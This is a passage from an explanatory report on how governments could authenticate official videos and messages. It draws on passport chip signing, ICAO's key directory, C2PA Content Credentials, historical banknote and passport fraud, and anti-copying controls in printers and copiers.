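### How many copies keep at least one layer

The survival rate of a layer is the share of copies on which the checker can still read it. Suppose that metadata survives on 20% of copies of a ministry's video, the watermark on 80% and the fingerprint on 70%. These are made-up numbers for illustration. The chance that a copy has lost all three, if the losses are independent, is

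(1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.80) × (1 − 0.70) = 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.048

On this assumption, about 95% of copies keep at least one layer, which is much better than any layer alone. But the losses aren't independent, because cropping a clip, filming it off a screen and compressing it again damages all three layers at once. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026), a study of AI image editing, recommends using such editing to stress-test every signal inside the content, both watermarks and fingerprints.

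Suppose now that people handle 80% of the copies gently and 20% roughly. In the table, each layer has the same overall survival rate as before.

| | Gentle handling (80% of copies) | Rough handling (20% of copies) | All copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata survives | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Watermark survives | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| Fingerprint survives | 85% | 10% | 70% |
| At least one survives | 99.4% | 28% | 85% |

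The share of copies with no surviving layer has tripled, from 5% to 15%, although no single layer fails more often. At the extreme, every copy that loses its watermark also loses the other two layers. The share of copies with at least one layer left then falls to 80%, the survival rate of the watermark alone, and the other layers add nothing. To find where it stands between these cases, an issuer has to collect real copies and test all the layers on each one. Measuring each layer separately doesn't show how often they fail together.

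Layers can also fail together when the copy is intact. A watermark and a fingerprint both depend on a database, so a server failure or a missing record disables both. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists these cases among the possible results. Software can check signed metadata offline if it already holds the required certificates, so the metadata is worth including even if only a fifth of copies keep it, especially for warnings during a flood or a war.

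### Layers against forgers and layers against loss

Both calculations above multiply small probabilities. De Heij's gives the chance that a forger gets every feature right, and the ministry's gives the chance that a genuine copy loses every layer. Extra layers on banknotes raise the forger's cost, but on official media they mainly make up for layers that copies lose before reaching the viewer.

A careful cashier rejects a banknote if any feature is wrong, so each added feature makes the test stricter. But a viewer expects some of a video's layers of protection to be missing and relies on whichever remain, so each added layer makes the test easier to pass. If any one layer counted as proof, adding layers would help forgers, because they could imitate the easiest one.

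An issuer can avoid this by using the digital signature as the evidence of origin and the watermark and fingerprint only to find the signed record. Microsoft's researchers recommend a similar approach. They examined 60 combinations of metadata, watermark and fingerprint results, and only 20 justified high confidence, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. In those 20, the file matched the hash in a valid signed record, which was either still attached or found through a watermark. The researchers advised showing the public only these results and keeping fingerprint matches for forensic specialists.

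This standard is much harder to meet than the 95% in the example suggests. Compressing a video changes its bytes, so its hash no longer matches the record even if the watermark survives. The watermark can therefore restore a high-confidence result when a platform has only stripped the metadata, but not when it has also compressed the video. In that case, a verification page can still show the ministry's original beside the copy so the viewer can compare them.

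Sometimes the surviving layers disagree. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) examines how a file's signed record and its watermark can each be valid and yet contradict each other. A cashier would refuse a note whose features conflicted, but a conflict in a video might come from a forger or from an editor's faulty software. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats such a conflict as a concrete reason for a person to investigate. A verification page should therefore report the conflict and show whom to contact, without choosing one layer over the other.

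## Signing passports and official media so that machines can check them

Passport offices have been signing data for about twenty years so that a stranger's computer can tell where it came from, and ministries are now starting to do the same with video. The chip in an electronic passport holds a copy of the printed details and the photograph, and the issuing state signs this data. The rules are in Document 9303, a standard from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel. The part on chip security in the latest edition of ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2021) is 150 pages long, but the main check needs only the hashes, key pairs and certificates described earlier.

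### From the photograph to a national key

The chip keeps its contents in numbered files called data groups. Data group 1 repeats the machine-readable lines at the bottom of the data page, with the holder's name, date of birth and passport number. Data group 2 holds the photograph. When a passport office makes a booklet, its software

1. computes a hash of each data group;
2. puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with the office's document signing key;
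3. writes the signed list to the chip, with a certificate for the document signing key that the state has signed with its national root key.

The production line uses the document signing key all day, while the root key can stay locked away except when it is needed to certify the next document signing key. Secure Identity Alliance's *Understanding Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) in Passport Management*, a guide from an industry body, puts the working life of a root key at up to five years of document signing.

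At the border, the reader uses the printed lines to unlock the chip, which stops someone with a hidden reader from scanning a passport in a closed bag. The reader then carries out **passive authentication**. It hashes each data group, compares the results with the signed list, checks the list's signature, and checks the document signing key's certificate against the country's root certificate, which the border system already holds. The check is "passive" because the chip only supplies data and doesn't calculate anything.

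A forger who replaces the photograph would have to sign a new list with a key that the state has not certified. The forger can invent a national root key too, but the border system has the real root certificate, which arrived by a different route. The whole check therefore depends on one certificate that no calculation can prove genuine, so somebody has to deliver it reliably.

### A copied chip

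Passive authentication doesn't detect a copy of a genuine chip. Signicat, a digital identity company, points out that the copy passes because it holds the same data and signature. Regula's *Security Mechanisms for Electronic Documents* likewise explains that the check detects changes to the signed data but doesn't protect against copying all of it. The copy still shows the original holder's face, so it is useful only to somebody who looks like that person.

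**Chip authentication** closes the gap by giving each chip its own key pair. The chip can calculate with its secret key but never reveals it. The public key is in one of the data groups, so the state's signature covers it. The reader and the chip then use these keys to arrive at the same number without sending it. In the toy version below, each side raises 5 to the power of its secret number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23.

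| | Secret number | Public number | Shared number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 3 | 5³ leaves 10 | 17³ leaves 14 |
| Reader | 7, new for each passport | 5⁷ leaves 17 | 10⁷ leaves 14 |

Each side raises the other's public number to the power of its own secret and gets 14, then both use a key made from 14 to encrypt the rest of the conversation. A copied chip has the public 10 but not the secret 3, so it can't compute 14 and can't continue the encrypted conversation. Real keys are far longer.

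An older method, active authentication, has the chip sign a random number that the reader sends. It also detects copies, but a reader could instead send a number that encodes a time and place, then keep the signature as proof that the passport was there. Document 9303 makes both methods optional for issuers, so some genuine passports support neither.

A perfect copy of an official video is genuine, so the video doesn't need to respond to a challenge from an electronic reader, and it couldn't. A live call is more like a border check. In the Singapore case, fraudsters impersonated the prime minister on Zoom, and a fresh challenge that only a device holding a certified secret key could answer could have exposed them.

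### How a border learns another country's keys

States can give each other their root certificates directly. If every pair of ICAO's 193 members did this, they would need 193 × 192 ÷ 2 = 18,528 exchanges, and more whenever a state changed its root key. A state can save others some of this work by publishing a master list, which is a signed list of the root certificates it has accepted. ICAO has published its own master list since March 2020.

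States pass their certificates to ICAO through diplomatic channels. ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 24 ceremonies in 2025 to import keys, and at 13 of them a representative delivered the certificate in person in Montreal. By the end of that year the list held 536 certificates from 95 issuers, an average of between five and six each, and the edition of 24 September 2026 has 597. Border authorities need an old root certificate for as long as any passport signed under it is valid.

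The list is also part of ICAO's **Public Key Directory** (PKD), an online store from which border agencies download what they need to check one another's documents. According to ICAO's *PKD Governance*, the directory began with a request from member states in 2007. Membership is voluntary and cost US$18,421.85 in 2026. The directory had 110 participants in June 2026, according to ICAO (2026), including some that are not countries, such as the United Nations, the European Union and Hong Kong. Of the 107 participants that ICAO lists as having joined by the end of 2025, 101 are member states, just over half of ICAO's membership.

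A country outside the directory can still exchange certificates directly, and anyone can download the master list. Joining the directory doesn't guarantee that border officers check signatures, and in 2025 ICAO's assembly had to call on members to check them.

ICAO confirms only that a certificate came from the state named on it, and tells every state or company using the list to set its own policy on which certificates to trust. This limited role probably helps the directory to include governments that agree on little else, such as Russia, Ukraine, Iran and the United States. A border officer in one of these countries can confirm that another issued a passport and still turn the traveller away.

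### Signing a ninety-second video

If the ministry attaches Content Credentials to its ninety-second video ordering people out of a flood plain, its software has to follow C2PA's technical specification. The details here are from version 2.3 of December 2025, which version 2.4 has since replaced.

The software begins with assertions, which are statements about the video. C2PA (2025), in a paper answering common questions about the standard, counts 20 standard types. Every record must contain these two: a list of actions, such as "created" or "published", and a binding to the file. Others can give the place of filming or disclose the use of AI. The specification separates assertions that the signer makes from those it has gathered from elsewhere. If a press officer types in "filmed on Tuesday", that is a gathered assertion, and the signature doesn't make the signer responsible for it.

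The binding is a hash of the video file. The record usually sits inside the same file and can't contain a hash of itself, so the software leaves the record out of the hash and notes which bytes it skipped. The specification calls this a hard binding. Watermarks and fingerprints are soft bindings, which are not allowed to replace the hash.

The software then signs a claim, a short document containing the software's name and a hash of every assertion. The claim serves the same purpose as the signed list on a passport's chip.

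The software should then get a timestamp by sending a hash of the signature to a timestamp authority, which the Content Authenticity Initiative compares to a notary. The authority returns the hash with a signed date and time. Without a timestamp, the video's record stops being valid when the certificate expires. With a timestamp, somebody checking in ten years can see that the ministry signed while its certificate was valid. A film crew without an internet connection can add the timestamp later, as long as the certificate hasn't expired. The software should also record that the certificate authority had not withdrawn the certificate when the ministry signed.

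The certificate is included in the record, and the viewer's software traces it to an authority on the C2PA trust list. C2PA set up the official list in January 2024 and froze an earlier interim list on 1 January 2026. Any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets C2PA's published requirements can apply to join the official list.

The ministry itself has signed nothing so far. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, explains that C2PA has tightened its rules so that only approved software and devices sign the main record. The publisher puts its name in an identity assertion (defined in CAWG's *Identity Assertion*) and signs that with its own certificate. This is why Suspilne, the Ukrainian broadcaster, uses two certificates. Viewers' software checks the publisher's certificate against other lists, such as IPTC's list of verified news publishers. France Télévisions,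 the French public broadcaster, is on that list and signs its daily news programme.

An identity certificate costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars or euros a year, and IPTC expects that adding signing to a newsroom's production system will cost more. In July 2026, IPTC listed seven approved commercial tools that a newsroom could build into its systems, but knew of only one with built-in support for the setup it recommends.

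Version 2.3 has two additions that matter for governments. One embeds a record in plain text using characters that the screen doesn't display. Text messages might one day carry credentials this way, though a retyped copy would lose them. The other addition covers live video. In July 2026, IPTC knew of demonstrations but no regular production use, so an emergency address on live television, the format of the fake Putin speech, doesn't have this protection yet.

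### A broadcaster trims it to thirty seconds

Suppose a broadcaster wants to air thirty seconds of the ministry's video. If its editing software supports Content Credentials, the software first checks the ministry's record as any viewer would. It then makes the shorter clip, hashes it and writes a new record. This record lists the trimming as an action and the ministry's video as an "ingredient", the standard's word for source material. It also includes the result of the check and a copy of the ministry's record. The software signs the new record, and the broadcaster adds its own identity assertion.

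A viewer who puts the clip through a checking tool gets these results:

| What the tool checks | Result | What the viewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| The clip against the hash in the broadcaster's record | Match | Nobody has changed the clip since the broadcaster's software signed it |
| The broadcaster's signatures, certificates and timestamp | Pass | Approved software made the clip, and the broadcaster published it |
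| The signatures in the ministry's record | Pass, if the tool has a list that covers the ministry | The ministry signed a video |
| The ministry's hash | Not checked, because the full video isn't there | Nothing directly |

The specification requires checking tools to test the hash only in the newest record, so the viewer relies on the broadcaster and its software to know that the thirty-second clip came from the ministry's ninety-second video. This is reasonable when the clip carries the name of a known broadcaster, but much less so when it comes from an unknown account.

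Trimming can also change the meaning. Suppose the minister says, "Everyone on the east bank must leave by six. If you live on the west bank, stay indoors and keep the roads clear." A clip that ends after the first sentence omits the instructions for west-bank residents but still passes every check. The signature shows that the ministry signed the whole message, and the broadcaster is responsible for choosing the clip.

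The ministry can reduce the problem by cutting and signing thirty-second and fifteen-second versions itself, so that broadcasters can use them without trimming. IPTC similarly advises publishers whose websites produce pictures in several sizes to sign every version. Each record could also include a link to the full video on the ministry's website. The ministry could also hash each few-second segment separately, as the specification does for live video, so that a tool could check an untouched stretch against the ministry's signature. That wouldn't help if the editing software compressed the clip again.

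If the broadcaster's software doesn't support Content Credentials, it may drop the old record, and the viewer will find no credentials. Or it may copy the record into the new file, whose hash no longer matches, so an honest edit looks like tampering. IPTC admits that the tools can't tell an innocent change from a malicious one. If a ministry tells the public to distrust any video that fails the check, people will therefore call some genuine clips forgeries.

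### Passports and Content Credentials compared

| Element | Passport chip | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| What the signature covers | Hashes of the holder's data, in a fixed format | Hashes of assertions, most of which are optional |
| Who signs | The passport office | Approved software or a device, with a separate signature for the publisher |
| Who certifies the signer | The issuing state | A certificate authority, usually a company |
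| How the checker gets the root certificate | Diplomatic exchange, master lists and ICAO's directory | It comes with the checking software |
| Who decides which roots to accept | Each state, for its own borders | C2PA, the maker of the checking software and, in some tools, the user |
| How signatures last | The certificate stays valid for as long as the passports signed under it | A timestamp shows that the certificate was valid at signing |
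| Exact copies | A threat, which chip authentication addresses | Harmless |
| Changes after signing | None, so new details mean a new passport | A new record on top of the old one |

The most important differences are who certifies the signer and who decides which roots to accept. A passport comes from one of fewer than 200 states, which all know of one another. Anyone can publish a video, so C2PA needed a list that could grow to cover thousands of products from companies that had never dealt with each other. It did this by certifying tools. A viewer can learn from a camera's certificate that the camera handles its records properly, but not that the person holding it works for a ministry.

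Passports and official media also differ in who decides which certificates to accept. A border agency employs people to do this, while a viewer relies on decisions already made by an app's maker. In a note on designing trust lists, Paquin puts lists for particular fields, such as news, outside C2PA's remit and leaves the checking tool to choose among them. IPTC provides such a list for news publishers. It admits bodies that publish journalistic news, without judging the quality of that news, so a flood agency or a finance ministry would not easily qualify.

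### Who should vouch for a ministry's key

The quickest route for a ministry is to buy a certificate from a company on an existing list, because the software already exists. C2PA defends such certificates by noting that web browsers and PDF files have relied on them for decades. That is a good answer to doubts about the certificates, but it doesn't settle who should control the list. The members of C2PA's steering committee are the BBC and nine companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A government might reasonably hesitate to let such a body decide whether phones recognise its evacuation orders, particularly if the government is in a dispute with one of those companies or with the country where the company is based.

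There is also disagreement over whether the system is ready. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a summary of a longer technical study, concludes that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. An evacuation order surely belongs in that group. That is a reason for a ministry to keep its official website and its public list of what it has issued alongside any signature. It is a weaker reason not to sign, because an unsigned video gives viewers even less evidence of where it came from.

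Austria has published the authentic text of its federal laws as signed electronic documents since 2004. The electronic edition of the EU's Official Journal is also signed and has had legal force since July 2013. Unlike video schemes, gazettes are required by law to be complete. A statute that isn't in the gazette isn't in force, so a missing entry is strong evidence that a supposed statute is not valid law. A ministry could adopt a similar rule for a narrow class of messages, such as evacuation orders, by promising to publish every one, signed, on a single page.

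The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) signs PDF files of bills, laws and other federal documents on behalf of the bodies that wrote them. This suggests that one central office could sign for dozens of ministries, leaving fewer keys to guard and fewer names for the public to learn. Signed GPO files also show an eagle emblem. PDF software can check the signature behind the emblem on screen, but the signature can't be checked on a printed copy.

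The EU has gone furthest in law with the electronic seal, a digital signature that belongs to an organisation and not a person. Under its 2014 regulation on electronic identification, a court must presume that a document with a "qualified" seal is intact and came from the body named, unless somebody shows otherwise. Private companies issue most of the certificates for these seals. Each member state supervises the companies based there and publishes a trust list of those that qualify, so it controls the list without having to run the technology. The other member states recognise that list. C2PA names the EU's list among the models for its own, and its specification says that checking tools should let users add other lists, so a tool could accept EU authorities if their certificates met the technical requirements.

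ICAO's directory is the obvious model for recognition beyond a region like the EU. States have already extended it from passports to identity cards, signed barcodes on visa stickers and, from January 2022, proof of vaccination. ICAO decided to keep the vaccination list free for everyone, and a Luxembourg state agency supplied the hardware and software. The signed barcodes are also worth copying for paper notices. The code on the fake Mississippi advisory could have led anywhere, but a signed barcode contains the issuer's data and signature, which an app with the right certificate can check offline.

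A directory for official messages would be harder to run than one for passports. A country usually has one passport authority but may have hundreds of ministries, police forces and city governments that issue warnings. Each would need a certificate signed with the national root key, and somebody would have to remove bodies that closed or changed their names. After a coup, whoever controlled the building where the root key was kept would control the key. Like ICAO's directory, this one couldn't settle which of two rival governments was legitimate, but viewers could use it to check which of them had signed a message.

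The hardest part would be getting the trust list onto phones. ICAO's certificates reach border agencies, which have staff to install them. By the end of 2025, only fifty companies were using the directory's data, in a pilot scheme. Hardly any viewers will install a trust list themselves, so Apple, Google and the large platforms would have to include it, and governments can't assume that they will.

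A newsroom doesn't have to wait for them. C2PA's specification lets a checking tool keep an "address book" of individual certificates that the user has chosen to trust. An editor could collect the ministry's certificate in person, as ICAO does in Montreal, and the newsroom's software would then recognise videos signed with it.

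## Keeping forgers from obtaining genuine documents and signatures

When a document becomes very hard to copy, fraudsters look for ways to get a genuine one, a shift criminologists call displacement. *Detecting morphed passport photos* (Robertson, Mungall and colleagues, 2018) describes how this happened with passports. Officials are likely to notice an altered or copied booklet, so fraudsters now try to get a passport office to issue a real one to the wrong person. The paper cites government and industry reports for this but gives no figures on how many fraudsters have changed their methods.

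Digital signatures will probably push forgers the same way. As long as most official videos are unsigned, a forger can leave the signature out. Once viewers expect a signature, the forger has to steal the ministry's key, get a certificate in its name or persuade someone at the ministry to sign.

### The Portuguese banknotes of 1925

In 1924 Artur Alves Reis, a Portuguese businessman in jail for embezzlement, realised that he didn't need to forge banknotes if he could order them from the printer. *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis* (Wigan, 2004) recounts that Reis had noticed the Bank of Portugal had no department responsible for preventing duplicate note numbers. He forged contracts that authorised him to have notes printed for Angola, then a Portuguese colony. In December an accomplice, the Dutch businessman Karel Marang, took the contracts to Waterlow & Sons, a London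 firm that already printed notes for the bank. The conspirators told the firm that the plan had to stay secret because the bank's directors were bitterly divided over it.

Sir William Waterlow, the firm's chairman, asked for the bank's permission, but he let Marang deliver the letter. The reply was another of Reis's forgeries. According to Spink's *The Portuguese Banknote Case*, the firm's representative in Lisbon wrote several times to object, but Sir William dismissed his concerns. Sir William also wrote to the bank himself, but that letter never arrived.

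Waterlow used the Bank of Portugal's own plates to print 200,000 notes of 500 escudos, worth about £1 million, for a fee of £1,500. When a suspicious bank manager sent one to the Bank of Portugal, it replied that the note was perfectly good. Reis used the money to found a bank, which began buying shares in the Bank of Portugal, the only body that could act against counterfeiters of its notes. In July Marang ordered another 380,000. This time Sir William noticed that the serial numbers duplicated those of existing notes, but another forged letter reassured him.

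The serial numbers were the one thing that could expose the notes, but only to somebody who saw two with the same number. Suppose that 800,000 notes were in circulation, 600,000 of them genuine and 200,000 duplicates. Somebody who compared *n* notes picked at random could expect to find

matching pairs = 200,000 × (*n* ÷ 800,000)²

A shop handling 120 notes a day would have had about one chance in 220 of holding a pair with the same serial number on any given day. The central bank could have expected to find a pair by comparing about 1,800 notes, which would have taken a few clerks a day or two. But it didn't look until December 1925, after a teller at a moneychanger in Porto reported that many brand-new notes were out of numerical order. A weekend search then found four pairs.

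The bank withdrew every note of that design. It had issued 600,000, and by the first deadline the public had handed in 715,577. The final count of unauthorised notes was 209,718. Waterlow's experts showed the bank how to tell the unauthorised notes from its own, but by then it had promised to exchange them all. In 1932 the House of Lords ruled, by three votes to two, that Waterlow had to bear the bank's full loss.

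Libya's central bank more recently found a surplus in the same way, by comparing totals, when it withdrew a 50-dinar note that the authorities in the east of the country had ordered from Russia. According to TrendsNAfrica's *Central Bank of Libya Uncovers Over LD 3.5 bn in Counterfeit Currency*, the printers had officially produced 6.65 billion dinars' worth, but 10.211 billion came back.

### Real passports for the wrong people

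A fraudster can apply for a passport with stolen identity details. A passport holder can also renew a passport with a photograph of a similar-looking client, who then travels on it. Or a traveller can borrow a lookalike's passport. The security features are genuine in every case, so catching the fraud depends largely on whether an official can tell two faces apart.

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested how well passport officers in Sydney matched people to photographs. Students approached the officers' desks, and a photograph of either the student or a lookalike appeared on a laptop. Thirty officers had ten seconds to judge whether each photograph showed the student. They wrongly accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs and wrongly rejected 6% of the valid ones. The test was easier than real life in some ways, because the valid photographs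 were only days old and the researchers could choose each lookalike from only 17 students of the same sex.

In a later test, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs. The officers took longer and were no more accurate overall. Years of service made no difference in any of the tests. White and colleagues suggest that officers can't learn from their decisions because they rarely find out whether they were right. Some officers scored 100% while others scored below 70%, on tasks where guessing would give 50%, so the researchers recommend choosing staff for their ability to match faces.

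Fraud is also rare, which makes these error rates more troublesome. A 2007 estimate is that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. Suppose an office receives 40,000 applications, all the fraud involves a mismatched face, and officers make errors at the rates in the Sydney test.

| | Applications | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 100 | 86 | 14 |
| Genuine | 39,900 | 2,394 | 37,506 |

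Only one in 29 rejected applicants would be a real fraudster. Officers who kept finding that the people they suspected were honest would probably become more lenient, and laboratory studies find that people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare.

Passport offices also use software to search for applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The software lists the most similar faces in the database, and an officer decides whether one of them is the applicant. In White, Dunn and colleagues' *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), each list had eight faces, and half the lists included the applicant. Officers who used such software every day were right on 48% of lists, the same as untrained people. Always answering "not there" would have scored 50% but caught no fraud. Seven specialist examiners scored 69%. They picked the wrong person less often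 than the others did, but missed the applicant just as often.

Fraudsters have also begun to submit morphs, which are digital blends of two people's faces. A morph resembles both people, so one passport can serve both. Robertson and colleagues asked 80 members of the public to pick out digitally altered passport photographs. The participants flagged 48% of the morphs and about 25% of the genuine photographs. After brief advice on what to look for, one group flagged 71% of the morphs, and a group that also practised with feedback flagged 79%. Each group flagged only 7% of the genuine photographs. Half of the photographs in the study were morphs, a far higher share than a passport office would see, and morphing software has had eight years to improve since.

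Software may now help more than training does. Ngan and Grother's *Considerations for Implementing Morph Detection in Operations* (2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), concludes that some morph detectors are accurate enough to be useful in practice. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that the detectors are still improving, while ordinary face recognition software is not getting better at spotting morphs. Ngan and Grother also describe a simpler defence, in which the passport office controls how the photograph is taken. If staff take the picture, the applicant cannot submit a morph.

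### Guarding paper, printers and blank booklets

Issuers also have to guard against theft and dishonest staff. In a well-run passport office, the person who approves an application can't print the booklet, so a corrupt employee needs an accomplice. Paper mills supply security paper only to authorised printers, and the office keeps its blanks and printing equipment locked up. Staff count the numbered blanks at every handover and account for spoiled ones, so the office notices a missing booklet within hours and knows which number to report.

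Since 2002 Interpol, the international police organisation, has kept a database of lost and stolen travel documents. Only the country that issued a document can add it. A border officer anywhere can look up a passport's number, and a match means the passport needs investigating, however good its security features are.

The database is useful only when somebody consults it. In March 2014 two men boarded Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 with stolen Austrian and Italian passports. Both passports were in the database, but no country had checked them against it. The database also can't help with a passport that nobody has reported, such as one the holder has lent to a lookalike or one an office unknowingly issued to a fraudster.

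### The same controls for official messages

| Control for notes and passports | Equivalent for official content | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The printer confirms the order with the issuer directly | Staff call the official who supposedly asked for the message, on a number they already have | The official is genuine but the message is wrong |
| Different people approve and print | Two people approve each signature | Both believe the same forged request |
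| Locked stores for paper, blanks and presses | Hardware that holds the secret key and never reveals it | Somebody gets the hardware to sign a forgery |
| Numbered stock and regular counts | A log of every signature, compared with what the ministry published | A forger signs elsewhere with a stolen key |
| Interpol's database | Revocation, which is the withdrawal of a certificate before it expires | The viewer's software doesn't look it up |

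**Hijacked accounts** are the most common danger, because most official messages still have no signature. On 9 January 2024, a hijacker took over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and announced that the agency had approved investment funds that hold bitcoin, which it did only the next day. Anyone who checked the account name would have found it correct. The hijacker had gained control of the phone number linked to the account. Six months earlier, after trouble logging in, SEC staff had asked X to turn off the account's second login check, and nobody had turned it back on.

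A ministry should use login methods that don't rely on a phone number, remove access for staff who leave and regularly review its security settings. It should also keep signing separate from posting, so that a hijacker can post only unsigned messages, which will look suspicious once the public is used to signed ones. If the publishing system automatically signs every upload, a hijacker who gets in can issue messages with genuine signatures.

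Stolen keys are harder to notice than stolen passports because a thief can copy a key and leave the original in place. In 2023 hackers used a Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at the US State Department. A government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how they had obtained the key. The usual protection is a hardware security module, a device that signs internally and never releases the key, much as a passport chip does.

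To have a product approved by C2PA, a company must describe how it generates and stores its keys and how it prevents fraudulent signing, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* by the certificate seller SSL.com. C2PA has two security levels, and the higher one requires protection built into hardware. Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach it, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The certificate records the level, so a newsroom's software could, for example, require the higher level for any video that claims to be an emergency order.

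A ministry can't prevent **wrongly issued certificates**, since a certificate authority can make a mistake without the ministry's knowledge. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves hundreds of certificates, including one for Google's websites that somebody then used to spy on internet users in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trust lists, and the Dutch government, which had relied on the company for its own websites, had to find new certificates in a hurry. A ministry should therefore have a second authority ready. Web certificate authorities now enter new certificates in public logs, where website owners can look for any they didn't request. A similar log for public bodies' signing certificates would let a ministry find a false one before a forger used it widely.

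Staff who sign without checking make the same mistake as Sir William Waterlow. An urgent, confidential request to sign a minister's statement should make a press officer more careful, because secrecy stops people from asking questions. This helped both Reis and the scammers in Singapore, whose victim had signed a non-disclosure agreement with a fake prime minister. AI can now also imitate a minister's voice on the phone, so the officer should end the call and ring the minister's office.

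Two-person approval helps only if the second person checks separately. If the second approver sees only that a colleague has approved the video, one forged request can deceive both. Each should confirm something different, so one could call the minister's office while the other checks the finished video against the agreed text. Hardware modules can enforce two-person approval by signing only after, say, any two of five authorised people have used their own cards. With five cardholders, a ministry can still sign an evacuation order at night when some don't answer the phone.

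The signing system should also keep a log that nobody can quietly alter. The software can do this by including in each entry the hash of the one before:

hash of entry *n* = Hash(contents of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Changing or deleting an old entry in the log changes every later hash, so if the ministry sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every day, the auditor will notice. Staff can then compare the log with the public list of what the ministry has issued, as Portugal's central bank eventually compared the notes it received with the notes it had ordered, and look into any signature with no matching publication. If a forger copies the key and signs a video on another computer, the signature won't appear in the log, but the video won't be on the public list either.

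### Nikon's camera and the limits of revocation

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera attach Content Credentials to photographs. Within days photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw that let him obtain valid credentials for a picture from a camera that had no certificate, and Nikon suspended the service. Horshack later got his own camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). He didn't need the camera's secret key because the camera signed the image for him, just as Reis didn't need the printing plates because the genuine equipment printed his notes.

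Other camera makers are trying to ensure that a signed photograph shows a real scene. When Apple published the design of an iPhone mode that signs image data at the sensor, developers objected that a user could still photograph a screen, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a way to check that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject, though the service doesn't cover video. Such checks matter more to a newspaper that buys pictures from strangers than to a ministry, which knows who operates its cameras.

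Nikon told customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the service, so honest photographers lost the credentials on their pictures too, but the pug image still passed. C2PA's software can check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, yet PetaPixel found that the available checking tools didn't do so by default. When Horshack made them check, his images correctly failed. The tools belonged to other organisations, so Nikon couldn't fix this itself. Its service was still off a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

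A ministry can limit the damage from a revocation if it has timestamped its signatures. Suppose somebody steals its key on 10 March and the ministry finds out on 14 March. Videos it signed before the theft can stay valid, because timestamps still count after a revocation, as the Content Authenticity Initiative explains, and the thief can't backdate a forgery. Videos signed between those dates are in doubt, so the ministry should use its log to identify its own and sign them again with a new key.

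Some checking software may rely on the certificate's status at signing, which the video's record can include so that viewers can check it offline. But a forgery signed on 12 March would also pass this test, because nobody had yet reported the theft. To catch it, the software has to look up the certificate's current status. A ministry should find out in advance which tools do this by revoking a test certificate and seeing which tools still accept it.

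## Controls built into copiers, software and image generators

Locks, counts and logs protect an issuer's own presses and keys, but they don't stop a forger from copying a banknote on a colour copier. In the early 1990s the central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, set up a study group on the problem. Its successor, the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, has persuaded manufacturers to make equipment and software that block the copying of banknotes. Lawmakers and AI companies are now trying something similar with generators of images, video and text.

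### Machines that refuse to copy money

In May 2000 the G10's central bank governors authorised a system to deter counterfeiting on personal computers. The resulting Counterfeit Deterrence System, introduced in 2004, prevents computers and digital imaging tools from capturing or reproducing a protected note, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group. The group says several leading hardware and software makers adopted it voluntarily. According to Currency News, a trade publication, the system relies on a watermark from Digimarc, the company that later supplied the US Embassy in Guinea. The central bank embeds the watermark in the note's artwork, and when a detector in the device or program finds it, the copying stops and the user gets a message.

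Many colour copiers also check for an older mark. In early 2002 Markus Kuhn, a security researcher, was experimenting with a Xerox copier that would not copy banknotes, and traced this to a pattern of small rings on the €10 note. He called it the EURion constellation because it reminded him of Orion. Many notes have carried the rings since about 1996, as have some cheques and property deeds.

Central banks have never officially described the rings. They publish the newer system's purpose and the rules for lawfully reproducing banknotes, but not how the detector works. Software makers received the detector as a sealed component they couldn't inspect. With a digital signature, by contrast, everyone can know the method and only the key has to stay secret.

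### Dots that identify the printer

Xerox and Canon developed another control in the mid-1980s, partly to calm fears that people would use their colour copiers to counterfeit money. Many colour laser printers and copiers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page, recording the date, the time and which machine printed it. Investigators can use the dots to trace a copied note to the machine that made it, though the dots don't prevent copying.

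The public learned about the dots only in October 2004, when Dutch authorities used them in a counterfeiting investigation. By then, people had been printing letters, leaflets and leaked documents on these machines for years without knowing that each page could identify the printer. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group says that its own system doesn't track users and that independent tests have confirmed this.

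### Whether the controls work

There is little direct evidence that these controls reduce counterfeiting. Since the deterrence system doesn't track users, the central banks presumably have no count of the copies it has blocked. The US Secret Service found that digital equipment produced less than 1% of the fake notes it detected in the United States in 1995, and nearly 40% in 2002. In 2005, a year after the system was introduced, amateurs still accounted for about half the value of the fakes passed to the American public.

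That isn't a fair test, because older printers, software and dollar designs were all still in use. The central banks evidently think the system is worth paying for, as they renewed Digimarc's contract two years early, extending it to the end of 2029. The controls probably discourage opportunists, who use whatever printer is at hand, but make little difference to professionals with their own presses.

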